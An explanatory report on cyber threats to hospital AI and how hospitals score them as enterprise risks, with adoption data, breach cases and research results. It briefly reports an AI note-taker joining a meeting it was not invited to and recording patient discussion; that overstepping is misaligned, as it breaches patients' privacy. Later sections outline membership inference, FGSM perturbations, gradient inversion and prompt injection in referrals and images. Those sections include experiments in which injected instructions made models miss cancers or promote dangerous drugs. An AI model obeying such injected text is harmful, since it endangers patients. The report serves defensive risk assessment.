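# Cyber threats to hospital AI systems and how hospitals score them against other risks

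## What AI do hospitals use, and what is an enterprise risk score?

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to inform or carry out patient care. It analyses scans, alerts staff when a patient is getting worse, drafts notes and answers patients' questions. Like other hospital software, it runs on networked computers, so an attacker may be able to steal the data passing through it, change its output or shut it down. Hospitals have to weigh these threats against other risks, such as staff shortages, lawsuits and lost income. One common way is to give each risk an enterprise risk score, a number that combines how likely it is with how much harm it would do, on a scale used across the whole organisation.

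### The main kinds of clinical AI

Most of the AI in hospitals is either predictive or generative. Predictive AI sorts patients into groups or estimates the chance of an event, such as a fall, a readmission or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Hospitals have had predictive models of some kind for decades. Software that helps to interpret medical images usually counts as predictive too. Generative AI produces new text, such as a visit note or a reply to a patient's message. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, add multimodal systems, which combine images, text and measurements, and agentic systems, which plan and carry out a series of steps using other software. A single product can fit several of these categories.

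The most detailed adoption figures come from the United States. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers that 2,203 hospitals gave to an American Hospital Association survey between April and October 2025. Some 81% used AI of some kind: 77% had generative AI and 69% had predictive AI. Hospitals with any AI reported about nine of the sixteen uses on the survey's list. The uses closest to patient care were these:

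| Use | Share of all hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Drafting notes from recorded consultations | 73% |
| Predicting the course or risks of inpatients | 70% |
| Helping to interpret medical images | 55% |
| Clinical decision support | 54% |
| Writing messages to patients | 42% |
| Writing discharge summaries | 34% |
| Chatbots for patients | 32% |

The share of US hospitals using generative AI built into their electronic health records roughly doubled in a year. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports a share of 31.5% in 2024. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, not 77%, because the 2024 figure covers only these built-in tools.

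*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. This figure and the one from Richwine and colleagues don't show a decline, because Chang and colleagues excluded hospitals that answered "don't know", while Richwine and colleagues counted them as non-users. Chang and colleagues also found that 86% of hospitals belonging to a larger system used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

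These figures are all self-reported, and only about half of the surveyed hospitals replied. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang and Graetz, 2026) instead measured adoption of note-drafting tools using customer data from Epic, the largest American supplier of health records. In June 2025, 62.6% of the 2,784 hospitals on Epic had a note-drafting tool or were installing one. That is lower than the survey's 73%, but the method could detect only products listed in Epic's own marketplace. Three products (DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) made up more than 80% of the installations, so a problem at one supplier could affect many hospitals at once.

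Surveys of doctors give different results from surveys of hospitals. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians used AI for at least one purpose in their practice. The most common was summarising medical research, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. In November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported a survey by the company Doximity in which more than half of physicians used AI every day. Some of that use probably involves tools that doctors chose themselves, which a hospital would miss if it listed only the AI it had bought.

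### How data moves through a system

Medical imaging gives the clearest example of the path from patient to clinician. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes one working arrangement for CT scans:

1. The scanner sends its images to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), the hospital's store and viewer for medical images.
2. When the technologist finishes the examination, the PACS forwards it to an AI server in the cloud.
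3. The server works out which algorithms, if any, suit each set of images, and runs them.
4. The algorithms produce overlays, which are marks drawn on the images, and a structured summary of the findings.
5. The overlays go back to the PACS, where a radiologist checks them.
6. The summary goes through a message router to the reporting software, and a dictation macro inserts it into the radiologist's report.

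The output goes separately to the image viewer and the written report, and the radiologist is the last check on both.

Other hospitals handle every step in-house. *State of the AI*, a 2026 account of imaging AI that a hospital developed for itself, describes a program, DEWEY, that detects new scans and sorts them by the labels in the image files. DEWEY then sends each job to a computing cluster and returns the results to the PACS.

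A hospital that installs a model locally has to buy the computing hardware and keep the software up to date, as *Clinical AI in Radiology* explains. With a cloud service, the supplier does both, and the hospital always gets the latest version. This saves the hospital work, but patient data leaves the building and the model can change without any action by hospital staff.

### An example hospital

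The rest of this report uses an invented hospital with 400 beds as an example. That size makes it a large American hospital, and 96% of large hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, according to Chang and colleagues. The example hospital runs three AI systems.

The first is a mammography reader. It marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays and gives each examination a score, which the radiologist sees while reading the images. The hospital bought it from a specialist company and runs it on its own premises.

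The second is a sepsis alert inside the health record. It recalculates each inpatient's risk as new vital signs and laboratory results arrive, and shows nurses and doctors a warning when the risk passes a threshold. The company that supplies the record built the model.

The third is a cloud tool that drafts notes. An app on the doctor's phone records the consultation and sends the audio to the supplier's servers. Software there transcribes it, and a language model writes a draft note from the transcript. The doctor corrects and signs the draft, which then becomes part of the patient's record.

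Control over each step differs from one system to the next:

| Step | Mammography reader | Sepsis alert | Note-drafting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Hospital: X-ray machine and PACS | Hospital: vital signs and test results in the record | Hospital: consultation recorded on a staff phone |
| Interface | Hospital: internal network | Supplier: built into the record software | Supplier: app and connection to the cloud |
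| Model server | Hospital runs the server; supplier provides the model and its updates | Hospital runs the server; supplier provides the model and its updates | Supplier |
| Output | Hospital: marks and score in the PACS | Supplier designs the alert; hospital sets the threshold | Supplier, until the draft reaches the record |
| Clinician | Hospital: radiologist | Hospital: nurse or doctor | Hospital: doctor who signs the note |

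The hospital is invented, but it buys AI in the usual way. Among hospitals using AI to interpret images, Richwine and colleagues found that 73% got it only from sources other than their record supplier. The record supplier was the most common source of predictive AI, while generative AI came most often from third-party companies. Even the mammography reader, which sits in the hospital's own server room, depends on an outside company for its model.

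### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify the harm from a cyberattack by whether it destroys confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ties cybersecurity risk to the loss of any of these properties.

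Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the data. Data theft breaches it. For example, an intruder could copy recordings of patients' consultations from the note-drafting company's servers and offer them for sale without disrupting the tool.

Integrity means that data and software are correct and that nobody has changed them without permission. Tampering, the attack on integrity, is an unauthorised change to a model, its training data, its inputs or its outputs. For example, someone could tamper with the mammography reader's model so that it skipped certain tumours, or with its inputs by altering X-rays on their way to the reader. The radiologist might see the same wrong result in both cases.

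Availability means that the system works when staff need it. The main threat to availability is ransomware, malicious software that locks systems or data until the victim pays. If ransomware locks the health record, the sepsis alert also stops, because the alert has no other source of data.

Ransomware gangs often steal data before they lock it, so a single attack can compromise both the confidentiality and the availability of a hospital's data.

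Which loss matters most depends on what the organisation is for. A bank or a shop might well put stolen data first. John Riggi, a cybersecurity adviser at the American Hospital Association, argued around 2020 in *Why & How to Incorporate Cyber Risk Management Into Enterprise Risk Management* that hospitals should treat cyber risk first as a risk to patients, with the privacy of their data second, though still very important. On that view, an altered sepsis alert could be worse than a stolen set of notes, even if the theft draws the larger fine.

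### Enterprise risk management and the score

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the practice of assessing all of an organisation's risks together, including clinical, financial, legal and technical ones. It gives a hospital a common process for comparing, for example, a sepsis alert that fails to go off with a budget shortfall. *Integrating enterprise risk management to address AI‐related risks in healthcare* (Di Palma, Scendoni and colleagues, 2025) traces ERM's corporate origins to 2004 and to the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO), an American body that issues guidance on company governance. Hospitals adopted ERM as they came to be run more like companies. Traditional clinical risk management dealt with harm to patients, while other departments handled financial, legal and computer risks separately. ERM is a response to the worry that a risk affecting several departments will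 look small to each of them.

Threats to clinical AI cross departments in this way. Chang and colleagues asked hospitals with predictive AI who was accountable for evaluating it, and 41% named IT staff, the lowest share for any group listed. Most of the hospitals had evaluated their models for accuracy (82%) and bias (74%), but the brief gives no figure for security. A committee of clinicians could approve a sepsis model for its excellent accuracy without anyone asking who can change its inputs.

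The basic document of ERM is the risk register, a list of the organisation's risks, each with an owner, a score and a planned action. Quinn and colleagues recommend writing each cyber risk as a short scenario that names the threat, the weakness it exploits, the asset it hits and the harm that results. "Ransomware" alone would be too vague to score. Here is an entry for the example hospital:

| Field | Entry |
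|---|---|
| Risk | Criminals get in through a stolen staff password and lock the health record with ransomware. The sepsis alert is down for three days and staff treat some patients late. |
| Category | Cybersecurity |
| Owner | Chief information officer |
| Likelihood | 3 out of 5 |
| Impact | 4 out of 5 |
| Score | 12 out of 25 |
| Planned action | Rehearse sepsis checks on paper; test how fast the record can be restored |
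| Status | Open |

Likelihood is how probable the event is, and impact is how much harm it would do. The example hospital rates each from 1 to 5. On its scale a likelihood of 3 means "possible within a few years", and an impact of 4 means "serious harm to one or more patients". Multiplying them gives the score:

likelihood 3 × impact 4 = 12, out of a possible 5 × 5 = 25.

Many hospitals show the result on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side, impact along the other, and a score or colour in each square. Frameworks define the ratings differently, and some use longer formulas. The score is different from a risk tier, a category such as Low or Critical that determines how closely a hospital reviews an AI system.

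A score also depends on which protections the assessors count. Inherent risk is the risk before they count any protections, and residual risk is what remains once they do. The 12 above takes account of the hospital's existing backups and network barriers. Without those, the same people might have rated likelihood 4 and impact 5, for an inherent score of 20. That score is largely hypothetical, since hardly any hospital has no protections at all. For this reason, Quinn and colleagues mostly prefer the term "current risk" for the risk as it stands today, and use "residual" for what is left after the next planned action. Two hospitals can therefore record different scores for the same situation, so a reader has to know which kind of score is in the register.

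How a hospital responds to a risk depends not only on the score but also on its risk appetite, the amount and type of risk that an organisation's leaders will take in pursuit of its aims. Appetite statements tend to be broad, and leaders or managers turn them into narrower limits, which NIST's guide calls risk tolerance. The example hospital's board might say that it accepts very little risk to patients from software failures. The matching tolerance could be that the sepsis alert must never be down for more than an hour without a nurse checking patients by hand.

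The board has also decided that any risk scoring 10 or more needs a plan and a regular report. The ransomware entry scores 12, so it goes to the board's risk committee, where it ranks below a shortage of intensive care nurses at 16 and above a late building project at 6.

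## How is patient data stolen through hospital AI?

Patient data can leave a hospital's AI systems by two routes. In the first, someone copies records, recordings or images from a place where the AI stores them, or an employee uploads them to a service that the hospital hasn't approved. In the second, an attacker works out facts about patients from the model, which may retain traces of the records in its training data. All the real incidents described below followed the first route, while the evidence for the second comes from researchers' experiments.

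### Breaches at suppliers

An AI product that runs in the cloud needs a copy of some patient data on its supplier's servers. Three suppliers of AI to hospitals reported breaches in 2025 and 2026:

| Supplier | What it sells | Patients affected | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serviceaide | AI agents for IT support and workflow | 483,126 | Database left open to the internet |
| Xsolis | AI for managing cases and hospital stays | 1,396,519 | Phishing |
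| Lena Health | AI for coordinating care | Up to 3,651 | Security flaw that the company patched too late |

Serviceaide held a database for Catholic Health, a system of six hospitals around Buffalo, New York. Anyone who found the database could read it without logging in, according to Lopez's *483,000 Catholic Health Patients' PHI Exposed Due to Unsecured Serviceaide Database*. It stayed open from 19 September to 5 November 2024 and contained names, Social Security numbers and medical information. Serviceaide found no sign that anyone had copied the data but couldn't rule it out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Agentic AI data breach exposes 483,000 New York health system patients*. Despite that headline, the reported cause was an ordinary database error that a supplier with no AI could have made just as easily.

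The Xsolis breach also began with an employee, in a phishing attack, where a criminal tricks someone into giving away access. The reported cause did not involve the AI. The HIPAA Journal's *Xsolis Data Breach Affects 1.4M Individuals* dates the intrusion to 20 to 22 January 2026. The exposed data included Social Security numbers and treatment details. Xsolis' letter to patients, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), described the affected area as "a limited portion" of its systems, although it held data on about 1.4 million people, and said that someone "may have" accessed their information. The company's *Website Notice of Data Security Incident* (2026) is more definite, stating that investigators found the intruder had acquired files.

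The Lena Health breach was much smaller, but it did involve material from the AI service. The company kept patient data in a public cloud storage container, and in December 2025 a hacker exploited a flaw that already had a patch. Most of the stolen data came from patients of one client, Houston Methodist Hospital. It included recordings of phone calls about patients' health, according to the HIPAA Journal's *Starr Insurance Discloses Ransomware Attack*. The thieves claimed to have 19,542 recordings, including some of patients talking to the company's automated assistant.

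In all three cases, the attacker or passer-by needed no knowledge of machine learning. AI increased the risk mainly by giving hospitals a reason to send data to one more company.

### Recordings, logs and image servers

AI also creates sensitive data that hospitals didn't keep before. Traditionally, a doctor's note was a short summary, and nobody recorded the conversation behind it. A note-drafting tool adds a full recording and a transcript. A chatbot logs everything patients type.

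An early example came in 2024, when researcher Jeremiah Fowler found an exposed database at Confidant Health, an American company that provides care online. SC Media's *Misconfiguration exposes Confidant Health's mental health records* reports that the database held 5.3 terabytes of data, including audio and video of therapy sessions. Fowler also saw logs that appeared to come from a chatbot or other AI. Passwords protected some of the files.

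How much a thief could take depends largely on how long the supplier keeps the data. Suppose that 200 doctors at the example hospital each record 15 consultations a day on 20 working days a month:

200 × 15 × 20 = 60,000 recordings a month.

A supplier that deletes recordings after a month would lose about 60,000 of them in a breach, compared with about 720,000 if it kept them for a year.

Suppliers have a reason to keep recordings, since they can use them to improve their products. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, November 2026) reported a class action against Dayton Children's Hospital over its use of Abridge, one of the three most widely installed note-drafting products. The plaintiffs allege that the hospital let Abridge take recordings offsite for this purpose. Their complaint is about consent, and nobody has alleged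 that the recordings were stolen. But if the allegation is true, the supplier holds more data that could be stolen.

Medical images have been easy to steal for years. In 2019 the German security company Greenbone Networks checked about 2,300 internet-connected medical image archives, known as PACS, and found that 590 let anyone in, exposing about 24 million patient records. AI didn't cause this problem, but linking a PACS to an outside AI server gives hospital staff another connection to configure correctly.

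### Unapproved AI tools

Staff sometimes put patient data into AI tools that their hospital has never assessed, a practice often called shadow AI. An employee might paste a long record into a public chatbot to get a summary. The text goes to the chatbot company's servers and usually stays in the employee's account history. The hospital can't see the account, and it often has no contract with the company.

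The largest of the recent cases with a published count was at Johns Hopkins, which alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded data to an unapproved AI, as Diaz reported in October 2026 (*Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*). The data was in a spreadsheet covering admissions and treatment between May and September 2026. It listed names, record numbers and medications, but no Social Security numbers, according to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026). The hospital told the worker to delete the file and the conversation, and asked the AI company to delete the data.

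Other cases involved far fewer people. 葉 (2026) reports in *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* that staff at two psychiatric facilities run by Washington State uploaded patient data to ChatGPT, affecting 12 patients at one and 4 at the other. An employee at one of the facilities had repeatedly used a personal account to draft case summaries.

Researchers also make the mistake of sending study data to outside AI platforms. Loma Linda University Health (2026) disclosed that a file from a study of orthopaedic patients had gone to one in May, even though an ethics board had approved the study itself.

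An unapproved tool can also collect data without anyone uploading it. In Ontario, a doctor who had left a hospital still had a meeting invitation in a personal calendar. The doctor's AI note-taker found the link, joined a meeting of liver specialists and recorded a discussion of seven patients. Staff learned of it only when the tool emailed them a transcript, as McCarthy Tétrault's *AI scribes and privacy risks* recounts. The hospital told the doctor to ask the tool's supplier, Otter.ai, to delete the recording, but the doctor never replied, according to a regulator's letter in the AI Incident Database.

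Surveys suggest that hospitals discover only some of these uses:

- 40% of hospital staff had seen colleagues use unapproved AI, and 20% admitted using it themselves, according to survey figures that 葉 cites from the HIPAA Journal.
- 70% of 151 healthcare leaders had found a tool built with AI that handled patient data without the IT department's knowledge, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet*, reports.
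- Nearly three-quarters of healthcare organisations at least sometimes deploy AI without formal IT approval, according to a survey covered by Gliadkovskaya (2026), in *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*.

The last survey came from Imprivata, which sells software for controlling access to hospital systems and so benefits when hospitals worry about the problem. None of these figures measures how often staff enter identifiable patient data. An employee who asks a chatbot to explain a drug interaction may break the rules without exposing any patient's data.

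These uploads are less serious than the supplier breaches in one respect, because the data went to an AI company and no criminal is known to have obtained it. But the hospital has still lost control of the data, and a later breach at the AI company could expose it.

### Extracting data from the model

A trained model stores numerical settings, called weights, rather than a list of patients. Training adjusts the weights to fit the patients' records. If the fit is too close, the weights can reveal something about individual records, and attackers can exploit this with four techniques.

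**Membership inference** tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on records from their training data than on new ones. The attacker enters a record, measures the model's error and guesses that the record was in the training data if the error is below a threshold. To choose the threshold, the attacker can train a similar model on other data and compare its errors on records inside and outside that training set.

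The attacker must be able to query the model and see its scores or probabilities. They also need most of the target's record already, which limits what they can learn. The attack reveals only whether that record was in the training data, but this can be sensitive. If a developer trained the model entirely on patients from an HIV clinic, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

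Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, tried this on language models trained on clinical text. They found leakage of up to 7%, on a scale where 0% is no better than guessing and 100% is a perfect test. Leakage here is the share of members that the test correctly flags minus the share of outsiders that it wrongly flags. For example, a test might flag 57% of members and 50% of outsiders. If 1 in 100 of the people tested were really members, the chance that a flagged person was a member would be:

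(0.01 × 0.57) ÷ (0.01 × 0.57 + 0.99 × 0.50) = about 1.1%.

The attacker started with a 1% chance and barely improved on it. But this is an average, and a few patients can be much easier to identify, such as those with very unusual records. The language models were also tiny by current standards, and the larger ones leaked more than the smaller ones.

In **model inversion**, an attacker works backwards from a model's output to an unknown fact about a patient. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) gives the classic medical example, using models that recommend a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's genes and background. The attacker had the model, some demographic details and the patient's actual dose. The attacker tried each possible gene variant in the model and favoured the ones that best explained the dose. This predicted patients' genetic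 markers more accurately than guessing from how common each variant was.

It is debatable how much of this counts as a leak of training data. The model has learned a real link between genes and dose, so the attack also works to some extent on people who were never in the training data. An attacker could also have learned the link from a published medical paper. The patient's privacy is harmed either way, but removing their record from the training data wouldn't prevent it.

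In **recovery of memorised data**, an attacker gets a generative model to reproduce part of its training data. The attacker needs no access beyond entering prompts and reading the results, but must be able to tell real records from invented ones. Results on medical data are mixed. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on intensive care notes into which they had inserted patients' names. Simple methods failed to recover any meaningful link between the names and medical conditions. But BERT, the type of model they used, mainly fills in missing words, and models that write long passages have more opportunity to repeat training data.

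AI models that generate medical images can reproduce the patient scans they were trained on. In *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce artificial scans, which researchers hope to share in place of real ones, then used software to check them against the originals. The models had memorised about 37% of the training scans, and about 69% of the artificial scans were copies of real ones. A thief without the originals would find it harder to tell which scans were copies, and the scans come without names. The finding matters most to a hospital that plans to publish artificial scans on the assumption that they show no real patients.

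A language model can also leak records that it looks up while working. For instance, an attacker can hide instructions in text that the model reads, which is called prompt injection. This attack takes live data, so it doesn't depend on what the model memorised in training.

Hospitals that train a model together through **federated learning** can leak patient data. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients' records and sends only the resulting changes, called an update, to a central server, which averages the updates. The records stay at the hospital, but each update depends on the records that produced it. An attacker who sees a single hospital's update can start with a random image, calculate the update it would have produced, and adjust the image until the two updates match. If the match is close enough, the image resembles a real scan from that hospital.

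This attacker needs the current model and one hospital's separate update, so the most likely attacker is whoever runs the central server. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2023) tested such attacks on medical images. It found that earlier attacks assumed unrealistic conditions and failed under a common training method, and it introduced a new attack that worked under that method. Updates based on one or two images generally leak the most, because larger batches mix data from many patients.

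### Theft of the model itself

A thief can get an exact copy of a model by stealing the file that holds its weights. Without access to the file, the thief can send the model thousands of inputs, record its answers and use them to train an approximate copy.

A stolen copy of the model could be disastrous for the supplier, because a competitor could sell the product without paying for the data and research behind it. The hospital's own copy still works, and no patient records have necessarily been stolen, but the hospital has two reasons to care. First, an attacker with a private copy can practise membership inference or test altered images without anyone noticing the queries. Second, the file may be on the hospital's own server, as it is for the example hospital's mammography reader, so the supplier could blame the hospital for the loss. A hospital that trained a model on its own patients'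 data has more at stake, because it is both the supplier and the source of the data.

### Records exposed and effort needed

The two routes differ enormously in what an attacker gets for the effort:

| Method | What it takes | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier breach | A deceived employee, an unpatched flaw or an open database | 3,651 to 1,396,519 patients in the three cases above |
| Upload to an unapproved tool | No attacker; one employee is enough | 4 to 3,182 patients in the cases with published counts |
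| Membership inference | Access to the model's scores, plus the patient's record | A yes or no about one patient, often unreliable |
| Model inversion | The model, plus other facts about the patient | An estimate of one fact |
| Recovery of memorised data | Many prompts and a way to recognise real records | Fragments of text, or scans without names |
| Leakage from federated learning | One hospital's updates and considerable expertise | Images, mostly from very small batches |

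A criminal who wants Social Security numbers to sell would choose the first method. Extraction makes more sense for someone interested in a particular patient, or for a researcher who wants to embarrass a supplier.

No extraction attacks on hospitals are known, but some could have gone unnoticed because queries for membership inference resemble normal use. The *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of American healthcare organisations, also warns that suppliers don't report leakage of training data or inference attacks, though it gives no count of such attacks. Even so, an attacker would have to repeat a successful inference more than a million times to match the Xsolis breach.

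### Does de-identified training data remove the risk?

Suppliers can de-identify training data by removing names, addresses and other details that point to a person. This makes a leak less harmful, because a memorised scan with no name attached is of little use to an identity thief. But de-identification doesn't remove the risk.

Most of the data in the breaches above wasn't training data. A service that coordinates care needs to identify the patients it calls, and a sepsis alert has to name the patient. A supplier could therefore train its model on perfectly anonymous records and still lose a million records that identify patients from its working database.

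Removing names may also leave other identifiers in the data. In June 2026, staff at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York put radiology data into AI tools for research, against the institution's rules. The data had no names or addresses, but it did include medical record numbers and the numbers the hospital uses to find each image (Stempniak, 2026, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*). These numbers are meaningless to an outsider, but anyone with access to the hospital's records could use them to look up the patients.

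Sometimes medical data can identify a patient even without a name attached. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with chest X-rays in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature of medical chest X-ray data*. They used a public collection with names removed to train a model to judge whether two X-rays came from the same person. It was right about 96% of the time. An attacker with one named X-ray of a patient could therefore search for that person's other images in an anonymous collection. In a large collection, even a small error rate would produce many false matches.

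De-identification does not stop membership inference either. The attacker doesn't need the name in the data because they already know whose record they are testing, and the model responds to the blood results and diagnoses, which de-identification leaves in the record.

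## How can an attacker alter the output of an AI system in use?

An attacker can make a clinical AI system give wrong results without altering the model, either by changing what the model reads, such as a scan or a referral letter, or by changing the result on its way to the clinician. Unlike data poisoning, which corrupts the model during training, these attacks leave the model unchanged, so checking the model file would not reveal them. Nearly all the evidence on these attacks comes from experiments.

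### Altered scans

A scanner sends its images across the hospital's network to the PACS, usually in a standard format called DICOM. If this traffic is unencrypted, a device anywhere along the route can read an image and pass on a changed copy. DICOM lets a scanner attach a digital signature, a code that stops matching if anyone edits the image. The signature can also reveal changes to stored images, but only if the hospital turns the feature on and the viewing software checks it.

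The point of attack determines who gets the wrong information. For the example hospital's mammography reader, there are three possibilities:

- If the attacker changes an X-ray before it reaches the PACS, both the radiologist and the AI see the false version.
- If the attacker changes only the copy going from the PACS to the AI, the radiologist still sees the real X-ray.
- If the attacker changes the AI's marks or score on the way back, the X-ray is real but the advice is false.

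Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known demonstration in *CT-GAN*, using generative AI to add lung cancer to CT scans or remove it. Their software redrew a small cube of tissue to match the surrounding anatomy. To test whether an intruder could reach the scans, they hid a small computer between a CT scanner and the network, with the hospital's permission, and intercepted the scan of a medical dummy. The image data was unencrypted. The PACS supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals didn't encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice". Some older equipment couldn't encrypt it.

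Three radiologists then read 80 scans without knowing about the attack. Sixty of the scans were fake: 30 had added cancers and 30 had real cancers removed. The radiologists later read 20 more scans after a warning that some were fake. The results section of the paper gives these success rates for the attack:

| Change to the scan | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 99.2% | 70% |
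| Cancer removed | 95.8% | 90% |

The paper's introduction gives slightly lower figures (99% and 94% before the warning, 60% and 87% after it), but its counts for whole patients are clearer. Before the warning, the radiologists reported cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. A prize-winning AI model for lung cancer did no better, reporting cancer in all 30 patients with added tumours and missing it in 26 of the 30 whose tumours had been removed.

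These errors could have harmed patients. The radiologists agreed that a third of the added cancers called for immediate surgery or a biopsy. The warning helped mainly with added tumours, but it also led the radiologists to suspect that some real tumours were fake.

The study had only three readers and covered one disease, but the technology has since become easier to use. Mirsky and colleagues had to train their own models on hundreds of scans. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedForge* that general image editors can now add or remove signs of disease in response to a written request. Their collection of edited scans covers 19 conditions.

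### Software that detects altered images

Researchers have responded by building detectors that look for traces generative models leave in an image. Building them requires many examples of fakes, and *M3Dsynth* (2023) supplied more than 8,000 lung scans altered with three generative models.

*Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes a deepfake detector that outperformed human experts on several types of medical image, using a collection of fakes from twelve generative models.

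Fakes are harder to detect when they come from a tool the detector wasn't trained on, which matters because a real attacker would choose the tool. *HexMIL* (2026) trains a detector on scans altered with one kind of generative model and tests it on scans altered with others. But it uses two public research collections, one of them from the CT-GAN project. A hospital's own scans come from many machines and settings, and a detector might flag scans from an unusual scanner as altered.

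### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a set of tiny changes to an input, calculated to flip a model's prediction. The altered image looks normal to a person. For each pixel, the attacker works out whether making it lighter or darker would move the model's score in the desired direction, then shifts it slightly that way. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), does this in one step:

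new pixel value = old pixel value + ε or − ε

Here ε is the size of the change, and the attacker picks plus or minus separately for each pixel.

The changes are tiny, but they add up. Suppose that the mammography reader gives scores from 0 to 100, that an X-ray has a million pixels, and that changing one pixel by one shade of grey moves the score by 0.00005 points. If the attacker changes every pixel by one shade in the harmful direction, the score moves by:

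1,000,000 × 0.00005 = 50 points.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.05 points. Real models are more complicated, but many have the same weakness.

Before a hospital relies on a model, security testers can check whether an attacker could alter its output. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents audit a clinical prediction model, using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and other attacks. The agents start with the trained model and a set of patient data, neither of which an outsider attacking a hospital would usually have.

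The attack is harder in a hospital than in a laboratory for several reasons. An attacker without a copy of the model must send it many queries, or practise on a similar model and hope that the changes also work on the real one. The altered image must also reach the model intact. A researcher can feed a file straight into the model, but a hospital's software may resize or compress the image first, which can erase changes of a single shade.

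The attacker also needs access to the image traffic. Someone with that access could instead add a tumour to a scan or remove one, which would mislead the radiologist as well as the AI. A perturbation makes more sense when no person looks at the same image soon afterwards, for example when AI decides which scans a radiologist reads first.

An attacker would find it harder to hide changes to the data behind the example hospital's sepsis alert than changes to an image. The alert uses a limited set of vital signs and test results rather than a million pixels, so each change would probably have to be larger. A nurse might notice a false temperature, and the next set of measurements would replace it.

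### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection affects AI systems built on language models. Such a model receives the supplier's instructions, the doctor's request and the patient's record as one stretch of text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains that many applications have no reliable way to separate instructions from data. A sentence in a referral letter can therefore affect the model in the same way as an instruction from the supplier.

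*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, for example someone who asks a hospital chatbot to override its rules and list other patients. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text that the model later reads while serving someone else. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that this attacker needs access only to a source the model will read, not to the conversation.

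Hospitals have many such places:

- **Notes and referrals.** Staff copy text from older notes and from other organisations' letters into the record.
- **Images.** Some models read both pictures and text. An attacker can write words on a scan that are too small or faint for a person to notice.
- **Retrieved documents.** Many systems look up guidelines or research before answering, and an attacker could plant a fake guideline among them.
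- **Software between the user and the model.** A malicious browser extension can add text to a doctor's or patient's question before sending it.

An attacker can plant a false statement instead of a command, such as a claim that a specialist has already ruled out a disease, and the model may treat it as true.

The example hospital's note-drafting tool works mainly from the recorded consultation, so an attacker would have to say something in front of the doctor to influence the draft. If the supplier later lets the tool read old notes and letters for context, anyone who can get text into the patient's record could also influence it.

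### Experiments on cancer images and medical advice

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether injected text could make models overlook cancer. They used 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT scans, skin photographs and microscope slides. In 594 attacks on four models, they put an instruction to report healthy tissue in the text prompt, in the image or in the image before it. The models missed far more cancers as a result:

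| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The first column shows that none of these general-purpose models was fit to look for cancer even without an attack, but the injection made all four much worse. Hiding the injected words in faint text worked about as well as showing them in large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the two Claude models. The researchers also tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of each model check the first one's answer. Only the ethical instructions helped, and only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 64.8% to 27.8%.

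Medical advice was even easier to manipulate. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports on 216 simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Half of the conversations included an injection. Some injections tailored a product promotion to the patient's situation, while others cited invented research in favour of a dangerous drug.

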